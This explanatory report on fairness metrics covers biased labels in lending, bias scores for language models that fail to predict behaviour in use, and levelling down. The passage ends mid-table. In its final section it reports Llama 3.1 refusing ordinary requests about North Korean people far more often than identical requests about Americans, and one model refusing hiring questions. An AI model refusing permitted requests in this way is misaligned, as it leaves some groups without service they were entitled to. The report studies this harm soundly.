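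Suppose groups A and B each have 50 strong and 50 weak applicants. In each group, 40 of the strong applicants and 10 of the weak ones would repay. The most accurate rule approves the strong applicants and is right 80% of the time. Group A's labels are correct, but in group B a biased process has labelled a random half of the people who would repay as defaulters. According to these labels, only 20 of B's strong applicants and 5 of its weak ones repay. A model that fits the labels as closely as possible will refuse everyone in group B, because even the strong applicants seem more likely to default than to repay.

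| Rule | Accuracy by the labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Approve strong applicants in A, nobody in B | 77.5% | 65% |
| Approve strong applicants in both groups | 72.5% | 80% |
| Refuse everyone | 62.5% | 50% |

Equal opportunity excludes the first rule, because the bank must approve the same share of labelled repayers in each group. If it refuses everyone in B, it must also refuse everyone in A, where the labels are good and refusing everyone would greatly reduce accuracy. The second rule is the most accurate one left. It satisfies the constraint because the mislabelling affected strong and weak repayers at the same rate, so 20 of the 25 labelled repayers in B are strong, the same 80% as in A. An auditor who trusts the labels will conclude that the fairness constraint lowered the bank's accuracy by 5 points, when it raised it by 15.

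The theorem gives the conditions for this rescue. Let r be group B's share of the data, η the error rate of the best rule, and ν the share of B's repayers who have the wrong label. If mislabelling is the only bias, equal opportunity recovers the best rule when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

In the example this is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.2), or 0.2. If group B made up more than three-quarters of the data, the result would be negative. Group A would then be too small to offset group B, and the model would get its best measured score by refusing everyone.

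The constraint has to suit the type of bias. Equalised odds fails in the mislabelling example because the mislabelled repayers are counted as bad loans, which raises the best rule's apparent false positive rate to 40% in group B, against 20% in group A. Demographic parity fails if half of B's repayers are missing from the data instead of mislabelled, because the best rule then approves 30 of the 75 people who remain in B, or 40%, compared with 50% in A. A bank that knew how its labels were biased would not need a constraint. In the mislabelling example, counting each person in group B labelled as a repayer three times would recover the best rule.

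*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extended the result to any population in which the most accurate classifier is already fair and is robust in a technical sense. Wrong labels may be a more serious problem than small samples. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) simulated both and found that mislabelling affected fairness much more, and that the disadvantaged group's true positive rate fell the most.

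### Gains in both accuracy and fairness

Even with correct labels, a bank may be using a rule inside the frontier, in which case it can improve both fairness and accuracy. This may be hard to detect because the bank never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that the outcomes a bank does see are sometimes enough to establish that its current yes-or-no algorithm is off the frontier. In those cases, they can construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

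Better data can also help, but the right kind depends on why a model makes more errors in one group. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) divides the gap in error rates into parts due to variance, bias and noise. Variance comes from training on a limited sample, and a bank with few past borrowers from group B can reduce it by collecting more records. Bias, in this statistical sense, means that the type of model fits one group badly. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available variables. If credit scores predict repayment less accurately for group B, collecting scores from more borrowers will not reduce the noise, and the bank needs other information, such as rent payments. Until it has that information, it can equalise the error rates only by making its predictions for some borrowers less accurate than they could be.

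Such joint gains occur in practice. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites projects that improved accuracy and fairness together by gathering more data or by accounting for bias in the data they had.

### Frontiers estimated from limited data

The frontier is defined for a whole population, but developers only have samples. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study how this affects a single linear model that must serve two groups, as US lending law is commonly understood to require. A planner decides how much weight to put on each group's errors and looks for the model with the lowest weighted total. Because the planner has to estimate that model from a sample, the estimated model falls short of the intended point on the frontier.

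The total loss can be small while the effect on each group is large. Suppose a model has one coefficient, whose ideal value is 0 for the first group and 2 for the second. With squared errors and equal weights, the best compromise is 1, which gives each group an error of 1 (ignoring noise). Fitting the model to limited data might give 1.1 instead. The errors are then 1.21 and 0.81. Their average has risen by only 1%, but the first group's error is up 21% and the second's is down 19%. The planner has unintentionally favoured the second group, and would not notice by checking the average.

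Equal sample sizes do not guarantee that the groups share this loss of accuracy equally. The same model makes predictions for both groups, so data from either can improve predictions for both. But an error in a coefficient reduces accuracy more in a group whose characteristics vary more widely.

Fallah and colleagues also derive how a planner should divide a fixed data budget between groups. If a bank already knows its applicants' characteristics from application files and lacks only repayment records, it should collect more of these records from the group that has more weight in its objective, less predictable outcomes or more varied characteristics. If the bank has to learn the applicants' characteristics from the same sample, and the groups need very different models, it should collect closer to equal numbers from each, even if it gives one group more weight.

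### Is the trade-off real?

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object to treating fairness and accuracy as opposites. Accuracy normally means agreement with the labels, which past discrimination can corrupt. Their example is redlining, in which lenders marked creditworthy black applicants as likely defaulters. A model that correctly classifies these applicants as creditworthy is scored as less accurate. Cooper and Abrams argue that researchers who acknowledge that labels are biased and then score models against them are setting fairness "in trade-off with unfairness". They also object to the phrase "cost of fairness" because it requires only the advocates of fairness to justify themselves, when one could equally talk about the cost of accuracy.

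The mislabelling example shows that this objection can be correct. But suppose group B's labels were right, and only 20 of its strong applicants and 5 of its weak ones would repay. The bank would have the same data, but equal opportunity would now reduce true accuracy from 77.5% to 72.5%, and 30 of the 50 borrowers approved in group B would default. The earlier conclusion depended on knowing that the two groups were equally qualified, which nobody could learn from the labels.

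A mathematical argument alone also cannot settle whether the real labels are biased. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, prove that there is always some ideal population in which a classifier can be both perfectly fair and as accurate as possible, even if the same classifier shows a trade-off on the data at hand. Such a population exists whether or not the real labels are biased, so its existence is not evidence of bias.

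Anyone who claims label bias therefore has to support the claim with evidence from outside the labels. Such evidence exists in some fields. Blum and Stangl cite research on offences that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. They also cite a field experiment on hiring discrimination to support the idea that the people who score résumés may be biased. Label bias is harder to show in loan repayment, because a borrower either repaid or did not, and an applicant whom the bank refused has no repayment record that could be wrong. The redlining example is therefore more convincing for a model trained on lenders' past decisions than for one trained on repayments, where the likelier problem is that people are missing from the data. Still, Blum and Stangl describe biased data as hard to recognise, so a bank that has never checked its labels cannot assume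 they are sound.

Checking may require more data about the disadvantaged group, which Cooper and Abrams also object to. In the United States, many of these groups already live under more surveillance than others, and disclosing some information is riskier for some people. A transgender applicant, for example, may face discrimination for disclosing their gender identity. Cooper and Abrams propose treating surveillance as a constraint and asking how much of it a given improvement in fairness would justify, which might be none or might be the collection of a few informative variables.

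## Experiments comparing bias scores with model behaviour in use

The theorems apply to systems whose decisions can be counted, such as a bank's loan approvals. Chatbot developers cannot count the effects of everything a chatbot will write, so they score it before release on short, artificial prompts. Researchers have tested whether these scores predict how a model behaves in more realistic use.

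Early experiments compared two types of metric. An intrinsic metric measures something inside the model, such as its word embeddings. An extrinsic metric measures bias in a task, such as working out whether "she" in a sentence refers to the doctor or the nurse. Intrinsic metrics are convenient because a developer can compute them once, before deciding what the model is for, but they are of little use unless they predict extrinsic bias. In 2021, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the two types across hundreds of trained models and found no reliable correlation. Two studies in 2022, one by Cao and colleagues and one by Delobelle and colleagues, also found weak links. Jin and colleagues, however, found that intrinsic biases carried over to tasks. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues suspect that these studies conflict because they used inconsistent metrics.

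The meanings of these terms have since shifted. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) point out that some researchers now call next-word probabilities intrinsic, although a model also uses them to write. Others call any test intrinsic if it comes before fine-tuning (further training for a particular task). Lum and colleagues also doubt that extrinsic metrics are much better. BBQ is extrinsic because the model answers questions, but few people ask a chatbot to guess whether an unnamed girl or boy is bad at maths.

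### Occupations in stories, personas and exercises

Lum and colleagues tested these doubts on gender and occupation, the most common subject of bias tests for language models. They adapted their standard test from BIG-bench, a public collection of tasks. They gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and added up the probabilities it assigned to 11 male next words, including "he" and "boy", and to 11 female ones. They then rescaled the two totals to sum to 1. They repeated this for 20 occupations held mostly by women and 20 held mostly by men.

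Let m be the male total for an occupation and f the female total. The researchers computed three metrics:

- neutrality, the average of |m − f|, which is 0 only if every occupation is evenly split
- skew, the average of m − f, in which male and female leanings cancel out
- stereotype, the average of the total for the gender that mostly does the job minus the total for the other gender

The three can give very different verdicts. Suppose there are only two occupations, nurse and carpenter.

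| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Male total, nurse | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Male total, carpenter | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Neutrality | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Skew | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Stereotype | 0.7 | 0 |

Model 2 makes nearly everyone male but gets a perfect stereotype score, because its bias about carpenters, which fits the stereotype, cancels out its bias about nurses, which goes against it.

For the comparison with realistic use, Lum and colleagues asked for three kinds of longer text about the same 40 occupations: a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a persona (a short character sketch that designers use to imagine their customers), and a paragraph for someone learning English. They generated at least 30 texts per occupation for each task and classed each text as male or female by its pronouns. They then applied the same three formulas to the shares of male and female texts. They call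 such tests RUTEd, for "realistic use and tangible effects".

They ran the longer tests on nine models: three sizes of Llama-2, four sizes of Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 and Mixtral. They had no access to next-word probabilities for GPT-4 and Mixtral, so they could run the standard test on only the other seven. The rank correlations below compare the standard test with the longer ones for those seven models. A value of 1 means both tests put the models in the same order, and −1 means the orders are opposite.

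| | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. No metric had a positive correlation in all three tasks, and no task had positive correlations for all three metrics.

Suppose a company uses the standard test to choose the least biased model for a storytelling app. Among the three sizes of Llama-2, the middle one gets the least biased score on the standard test. It was the least biased in three of the nine longer tests, about as often as a size picked at random would be. Among all seven models, the one with the least biased score on the standard test was never the least biased in the corresponding longer test, while random picks would be right once or twice in nine.

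Seven models are too few for precise estimates. A rank correlation would need to be about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate link, and the 0.57 correlation for skew in bedtime stories might be real. Missing all nine also doesn't show that the standard test is worse than chance, since random picks would miss all nine about a quarter of the time. The rule for choosing a winner is also odd, because Lum and colleagues treated the lowest skew or stereotype score as the least biased even when it was negative. A model that made almost every character a woman could therefore win on skew. Even so, anyone who substitutes the short test for a longer one needs evidence that it works, and this experiment found none.

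Lum and colleagues checked whether averaging across occupations had hidden a correlation between the standard test and the longer tasks. They compared the Llama-2 models' results one occupation at a time and still found little correlation. They also tried ten wordings of the standard test and ten of each longer task. Scores on the standard test varied more with the wording, so its instability may partly explain the weak correlation.

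Results from the longer tests were also barely correlated with each other. The average rank correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and English exercises, and 0.18 between personas and exercises. A developer who tests a model's stories for bias therefore learns little about bias in its English exercises.

Lum and colleagues note that both Google and Anthropic had described a lower BBQ score as a reduction in bias. The experiment casts doubt on those claims only by analogy, because it did not include BBQ.

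The study also did not measure harm. Lum and colleagues worry that stereotyped stories could narrow children's ideas of which jobs are open to them, but no child heard these stories. The researchers wrote all the prompts, and parents may ask for stories in ways that produce more or less bias.

### Biases that carry over and biases that do not

Sivakumar and colleagues at Apple reached a very different result by using the same metric for both measurements. They gave four models sentences from WinoBias, a test in which each sentence mentions two occupations and the model has to work out which one a pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations, they took the rate at which the model picked that occupation when the pronoun was male and subtracted the rate when it was female. They calculated this difference first from the model's word probabilities and then from its answers to a multiple-choice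 question. The correlation between the two sets of results was at least 0.94 in every model.

They repeated the comparison with questions from a shorter version of BBQ. The correlations were at least 0.98 for age and 0.99 for socioeconomic status, but as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation.

These correlations show that a model that links nurses with women in one format also does so in the other. But a company choosing between models needs to know whether the less biased model in one format is also the less biased one in the other. Sivakumar and colleagues report the average size of the gap between male and female pronouns, in percentage points, for each of the four models, and these averages suggest that the ranking might change.

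| | From word probabilities | Multiple choice, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 22 | 11 |
| Falcon 40B | 29 | 27 |
| Mistral 7B | 34 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37 | 26 |

Llama 3 70B is the least biased in both columns, but Llama 3 8B moves from last place to second. The order of the models can change even when the correlation within each model is strong, because prompting can shrink all of a model's biases without changing their pattern.

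The two measurements also used the same sentences. Moving from word probabilities to a multiple-choice question about the same sentence changes the task much less than moving from "accountant is" to a bedtime story. This may be why Lum and colleagues found so little correlation even between occupations. Together, the two experiments suggest that bias scores carry over between similar tasks and become less informative as the tasks become less alike.

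Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, studied the larger step from stereotypes to decisions. The experiment used Chilean surnames, some of which are concentrated in the wealthy neighbourhoods of Santiago. Eight recent models were given only a surname and had to divide 100 points among possible levels of university prestige or types of secondary school. They all gave elite surnames more points for high status than common ones, by between 6 points (GPT-5.4 Nano) and 62 points (Gemini 3.6 Flash). A comparison with rare surnames that had no particular link to wealth showed that rarity alone did not explain the gap.

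The same models then scored 192 invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each applicant appeared with an elite surname and with a common one, and everything else stayed the same. In five models, including Gemini, the surname's effect was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, which X had set in advance as the limit for a negligible effect. The results for the other three were imprecise or borderline. Llama 4 Maverick was the only model with a statistically detectable preference for elite names, and it had one of the weakest associations between surnames and status.

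Across the eight models, the correlation between association and effect on decisions was 0.20, far from significant. That number means little by itself, because there were few models and the effects on decisions were so small that there was little to predict. The result for Gemini is more informative. An auditor looking only at associations would have rated it the worst of the eight, but surname had almost no effect on its decisions.

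But the main test made it easier for models to behave well, because every application contained clear evidence of merit and explicit instructions on how to weigh it. Stereotypes may have more influence when a model has less information, as they did in BBQ's short stories. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model that ignores surnames in this test would also ignore them when assessing a vague cover letter.

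### Selecting from a ranked list

A bias metric can fail to predict a model's decisions even when both come from the same scores. Cyberey and colleagues showed this in ten openly available models with 1.1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

In the first task, the models judged whether applicants suited one of four jobs. GPT-3.5 had written six résumés for each job, two each with high, medium and low chances of being hired. Each simulated contest had one applicant from each of the eight groups signalled by the applicants' names, and the one or two applicants the model scored highest were hired. In the second task, the models graded English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten countries, again with a limited number of places for the top scorers.

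After many rounds, the researchers compared the selection gaps with the gaps each bias metric had indicated beforehand. They compared each group with white men in the first task and with native speakers in the second. The table gives the correlations.

| | Résumés, demographic parity gap | Résumés, equal opportunity gap | Essays, demographic parity gap | Essays, equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
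| Average score gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Most audits of this kind use the average score gap, which was nearly useless for résumés. Earth mover's distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence compare the whole spread of scores in two groups, regardless of which group scores higher. They did no better on résumés, apart from a moderate correlation of 0.48 for Jensen–Shannon divergence.

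The rank-biserial correlation uses only the order of the applicants. To calculate it, pair every member of group A with every member of group B. If f is the share of pairs in which the member of A scores higher, and u is the share in which the member of B does, then

rank-biserial correlation = f − u

It is 1 if everyone in A outscores everyone in B, and −1 if the reverse is true.

In the earlier example, job applicants in group A scored 9, 5 and 1, and those in group B scored 6, 5 and 4. The groups' average scores were equal, but the size and direction of the disparity in selection depend on how many places there are.

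| Places | Selected from A | Selected from B | Group with the higher selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A |
| 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Neither |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Neither |
| 5 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | B |

The rank-biserial correlation also misses this. It is 0 because Group A wins four of the nine pairs, loses four and ties one. No metric that ignores the number of places can be right in every row. An employer that knows it will hire one person in a hundred would do better to simulate that choice and compare the selection rates.

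The rank-biserial correlation does better when a few extreme scores distort the average. Suppose group A scores 90, 88 and 10, and group B scores 80, 79 and 78. Group B has the higher average, 79 against about 63, but group A takes the top two places. Group A wins six of the nine pairs and loses three, so the rank-biserial correlation is 0.33 and at least correctly favours group A.

The résumé scores had a similar shape, with a long tail of very low scores and many outliers. The essay scores were more symmetrical, and Cyberey and colleagues say this is probably why most metrics worked better on the essays.

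The metrics' failures on résumés would have affected an audit. When the researchers used the usual metrics to rank the ten models by fairness, some of the more biased models tended to place too high. The errors also differed by group. Every one of these metrics understated the disadvantage to white women, while the average score gap overstated the disadvantage to Hispanic men. An employer that relied on the average score gap could have worked on the wrong problem.

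The rank-biserial correlation's strong result is less impressive than it looks. The simulation selected candidates from the model's ranking, and the metric summarises that same ranking, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed. The experiment involved no real applicants or hiring decisions. At a real firm, a recruiter might interview ten people from the list and hire the seventh.

Experiments of this kind are therefore better at discrediting a metric than at validating one. If the average score gap cannot predict which candidates are chosen when the model makes the whole decision, it's unlikely to do better once recruiters and interviews are involved. But a metric that does predict the model's selections may not predict what employers do or what happens to the people they reject.

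### Agreement between metrics

Another way to check a metric is to compare it with others meant to measure the same thing. If two metrics rank the same models differently, at least one of them is an unreliable guide to which model is less harmful. Agreement would not prove that either tracks harm, since they could share a flaw, as two tools for predicting reoffending would if both were based on arrests.

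*Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics* (Felkner, Lim and May, 2025) applies two bias tests to the same stereotypes, which come from a survey of LGBTQ+ people. The token probability test uses pairs of sentences that apply a stereotype to different groups, and measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the sentence about the minority group. The ideal score is 50%. In the entailment test, the model is given a statement such as "Riley is nonbinary" and must classify whether it implies another, such as "Riley is just confused". The right answer is always that the first statement implies nothing about the second. The main entailment score is the percentage of cases in which the model assigns the implication a higher probability for the minority group than for the majority.

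Token probability scores explained at most a third of the variation in entailment scores across six models, each tested in its original version and two versions retrained to reduce bias. Sometimes the two scores moved in opposite directions. After RoBERTa Base, a small model, was trained further on posts by LGBTQ+ people, its token probability score improved from 69% to 54%, but its entailment score worsened from 73% to 78%. A developer using only the token probability test would have concluded that the retraining had nearly removed the bias.

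Part of this disagreement may come from the procedure. The models needed extra training to do the entailment task, and Felkner and colleagues gave it to them after retraining them against bias, so the extra training may have undone some of the improvement. The models were also small and old. But the entailment scores were inconsistent with one another too. The researchers tried eight formulas for turning the same answers into a score, and only 5 of the 28 pairs of formulas gave even fairly closely related results. Felkner and colleagues do not recommend either method over the other, and suggest using both alongside tests of the finished application.

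The scoring rule also matters for finished text. HONEST, a widely used test, checks a model's output for hurtful words from a fixed list. *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?* (2024) scored output from the HONEST prompts for toxicity instead, which changed the assessment of every model. The prompts matter too, since only some tests use wording that invites a hurtful reply.

Asgari, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Metric and Model Agreement in Bias Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared seven metrics on eight models and nine collections of text. Metrics of the same type often gave unrelated scores, although the researchers had expected them to agree. HONEST scores, for instance, did not track toxicity scores. The DeepSeek models reversed the bias rankings that most other models produced, so the researchers questioned whether a method that reduces bias in one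 family of models will work in another. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (2025) likewise found that widely used methods ranked the same models differently.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two of the tests, including BBQ, could no longer separate the models because nearly all of them gave the neutral answer almost every time. The other eight all detected gender bias but disagreed on which models had more of it. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, agreement among the eight tests was 0.07, below the 0.12 that random rankings would average.

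The same model can do well on one test and badly on another. Mistral Large was the most stereotyped of the ten models on WinoBias, but when choosing between equally qualified men and women for a job, it picked each about equally often overall. GPT-5.2 was among the least stereotyped on WinoBias and scored zero on BBQ, yet it picked the woman for the job about four times in five. A company worried about stereotyped writing and a company worried about biased hiring could reasonably choose different models.

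On average, too, the models tended to follow male stereotypes when they wrote character descriptions or interpreted pronouns, but favoured women when they had to choose a candidate. Guey and colleagues then repeated the experiment with social class, and the models chose the working-class candidate over an equally qualified one from an elite background in 273 of 278 decisions. Training against stereotypes may have overcorrected the models' explicit choices while leaving much of their ordinary writing unchanged, in which case a single score cannot represent both.

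Guey and colleagues also considered whether the models were too similar to rank, so they added six weaker models, which should have made the differences easier to see. One test did become much more consistent, with different halves of its questions ranking the models in a more similar order. But agreement between the tests stayed at chance, so the researchers think the tests measure different things.

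This is the most likely explanation, but the evidence has gaps. The two most consistent tests did not include the weaker models, and the main comparison had only nine models, because one refused to make the hiring choices. Nine models are enough to rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement. Guey and colleagues also rebuilt the tests with only 12 to 40 questions each, and the originals might perform better. They estimate that reliably ranking models this similar would take about 38 hiring questions instead of 12, and about 250 requests for character descriptions instead of 40. Longer tests would make each ranking more stable, but the ranking for stereotyped writing might still differ from the ranking for hiring.

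## Scores that improve when people are treated worse

A bias metric that doesn't predict a model's behaviour can mislead people choosing between models. A metric does more damage when the easiest way to improve a model's score is to treat someone worse, because the developers who try hardest to look fair may then do the most harm.

### Equality by refusing more people

The bank in the original lending table fails equal opportunity, with true positive rates of 83% and 75%. It could pass by refusing five more of group A's good applicants.

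| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, group A | 83% | 75% |
| True positive rate, group B | 75% | 75% |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy, group A | 80% | 75% |
| Loans to group A | 60 | 55 |
| Loans to group B | 40 | 40 |

Equal opportunity now holds exactly, and the impact ratio has also improved. But this is levelling down, because five people have lost loans they would have repaid, the bank has lost the interest, and nobody in group B has gained anything.

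Few banks would deliberately treat applicants worse to improve a fairness score. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that this usually happens by accident, because most fairness metrics require two groups' rates to match without specifying what the rates should be. A bank satisfies demographic parity whether it approves everyone or no one. Developers usually pick the most accurate model among those that bring the groups' rates close enough together. Since changing borderline decisions reduces accuracy the least, that model tends to approve some borderline applicants in the worse-off group and refuse some in the better-off one.

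Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer. Suppose 100 white patients and 100 black patients will develop the disease, and the system identifies 90 of the white patients and 70 of the black patients. The hospital can lower the threshold for black patients until the system catches 80 of their cancers, though this leads to some unnecessary scans. If it cannot go further without an unacceptable number of false alarms, a gap of ten points remains. The hospital can still close that gap by raising the threshold for white patients until the system misses ten more of their cancers, which would make the metric perfect without improving any black patient's health.

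Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, to see whether standard software behaves this way. In each test they report, the gap narrowed because the worse-off group's rate rose and the better-off group's rate fell. Developers could easily miss the fall, since they tend to publish only the size of the gap.

To test whether one group's gain required the other's loss, the researchers replaced the limit on the gap with a minimum rate for each group. On the Adult census data, this raised women's selection rate as much as ordinary demographic parity had, without reducing men's selection rate or accuracy. The men's losses under the ordinary method had therefore been unnecessary for that gain. Raising women's rate to the men's original rate was also possible, but it reduced accuracy more.

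A minimum works only if it applies to something people benefit from. Requiring the bank to approve at least 83% of creditworthy applicants in each group would make it look for more good borrowers in group B, and refusing good borrowers in group A would not help it meet the requirement. A minimum selection rate of 60%, however, would lead the bank to make the 20 extra loans that lowered group B's credit scores.

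### How often it happens

Whether fairness scores improve because people are treated worse depends on the task. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite work on image recognition by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate in every group. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) reports that adjusting each group's cut-off to satisfy equalised odds lowered overall accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, with a similar loss in every subgroup. Part of the reason is that equalised odds does not allow any group a better combination of error rates than can be achieved for the group whose outcomes are hardest to predict.

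*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a less gloomy result for tabular data, which means rows of records like the bank's. The study tried eight methods on 44 tasks, such as predicting income or credit risk, and found something closer to a transfer between groups than to levelling down. Depending on the method, disadvantaged groups' selection rates rose by a large amount in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, while privileged groups' rates fell by a large amount in 31.3% to 62.5%.

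Even so, some of the privileged groups' losses were avoidable. When Chen and colleagues applied the best method only to the disadvantaged groups, those groups still gained, the others lost nothing, and overall accuracy was about the same as when they applied it to everyone. The system approved about one more person per hundred. A bank could probably approve the extra people, but an employer with a fixed number of jobs could not hire them.

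Levelling down also occurs outside the laboratory. In 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, settled a case with the US Justice Department by agreeing to change how it delivers housing ads. The settlement uses a metric called variance. For each ad, Meta compares each group's share of impressions (appearances on a screen) with the share expected from the audience the advertiser chose, then adds up the sizes of the differences and halves the total. If men and women are each expected to receive 50% of impressions, but men receive 40% and women 60%, the variance is (10 + 10) ÷ 2, or 10%. Meta has to keep the variance below set limits for most ads.

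For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) bought 36 pairs of identical ads and had Meta apply its new system to one ad in each pair. The system worked by the settlement's standard. In the 18 pairs that tested race, variance was always above 10% without the system and always below 10% with it. But the ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. The researchers looked more closely at an ad for a hair product, which they expected Meta to show mostly to black women. They made six comparisons, each between black and white users or between women and men. In four of them, both groups saw less of the ad once the system was on.

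The researchers made only six comparisons, using ads with $20 budgets for things other than housing. The two ads in each pair also went to different people, so they may have faced different competition from other advertisers. Still, fairness does not seem to require this loss of reach. Imana and colleagues tried splitting an advertiser's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, for less money.

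The settlement's metric would also allow worse treatment than Imana and colleagues found. It counts impressions rather than people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman would count as perfectly equal. Meta also has to meet the limits for only a percentage of ads, so it could leave out the biggest ones. Using data on political ads, Imana and colleagues estimated that a rule covering 81% of ads could leave out 79% of impressions. They did not find that Meta had done this.

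### Is equality worth having if nobody gains?

Philosophers have long debated levelling down as a problem for people who think equality is good in itself. Suppose a government makes access to public housing equal by abolishing public housing. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say this is an improvement in at least one respect, although the tenants are worse off and nobody is better off. The levelling-down objection is that this is not an improvement in any respect. It rests on a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can only be better if it is better for someone.

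One reply is that most egalitarians are pluralists, who care about how well people's lives go as well as about equality. A pluralist can accept that the bank's five extra refusals make the outcome more equal and still condemn them, because the harm to the five applicants matters more. This does not fully answer the objection, since a critic may deny that the refusals improve anything at all. But an egalitarian can also reject the person-affecting view. Many people think it would be right to take away a swindler's fortune even if every victim were dead and the money did nobody else any good.

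Egalitarians can also argue that equality benefits people in ways beyond the good being distributed. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss two American cases that a gap metric would score identically. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Decades later, Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Both places treated everyone equally by taking something away. Jackson's white residents gave up their pools to avoid sharing them, a signal to black residents that the city saw them as inferior. Benton County suspended licences temporarily, in support of same-sex couples.

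The bank's refusals have none of Benton County's justification. Group B's applicants would probably never hear of them, and the refusals put no pressure on anyone to improve the model. Mittelstadt and colleagues allow that a developer could deliberately make a model worse for a powerful group so that nobody would buy it until it worked for everyone. But that would be a protest, which has to be visible. Levelling down by an optimisation program is usually unintentional and can't be seen in a report that gives only the gap. Valuing equality therefore does little to justify the practice, unless one thinks equality matters more than anything else.

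Taking from the better-off group is much easier to defend when the supply is fixed. If the bank had money for only 100 loans, refusing five people in group A would free five loans for group B. Whether or not this was a good policy, it would not be levelling down, because group B would gain.

### Refusals that count as good behaviour

A chatbot can serve a group worse by refusing its requests. This is a quality-of-service harm, and most bias scores for written text miss it because they measure objectionable content, and a refusal such as "I can't assist with that request" contains none.

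In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to refusals in a bias audit. They wrote two sets of prompts about people who were either American or North Korean and who had, or had recovered from, various mental illnesses. One set asked a model how it would feel about, for example, renting a room to the person. The other asked what should be done in situations such as a request for housing assistance. Three models gave a total of 720 responses, 360 to each set.

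Two of the models, Gemma 3 and Mistral, never refused. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts in the first set and 20 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 2.15. In the second set, it refused 58 of 60 North Korean prompts and 33 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 1.76. The requests were the same for both nationalities, so their content would not explain the difference. Some of the refusals may still have been sensible, since half of the second set were requests for help in turning the person down.

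Many auditors reasonably delete refusals before they compute a bias score, because refusals contain nothing to score. Here that would remove 154 responses and hide the whole disparity in refusals. Keeping the refusals and counting them as unbiased can make the score even more misleading. Suppose a model receives 100 prompts about Americans and 100 about North Koreans. It answers 90 about Americans, 9 of them with bias, and 50 about North Koreans, 10 of them with bias. Among the answers, the bias rate is 10% for Americans and 20% for North Koreans. If the auditor counts every refusal as an unbiased response, the rates become 9% and 10%, so the disparity almost vanishes and the model's score improves because it refused half of the prompts about North Koreans.

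Kashif and colleagues found this effect when they ran seven instruments with and without the refusals. Two were lists of biased or hurtful words, one was a toxicity classifier, and four were language models acting as judges. The table shows the ratio of the North Korean score to the American score for the four instruments that could detect a difference. A ratio above 1 means the instrument scored responses about North Koreans as more biased.

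| | First set, refusals removed | First set, refusals included | Second set, refusals removed | Second set, refusals included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon (word list) | 2.16 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 as judge | 2.38 | 2.03 | 6.19 | 4.88 |
| Mistral as judge | 4.96 | 3.78 | none flagged | none flagged |
| HurtLex (word list) | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.50 |

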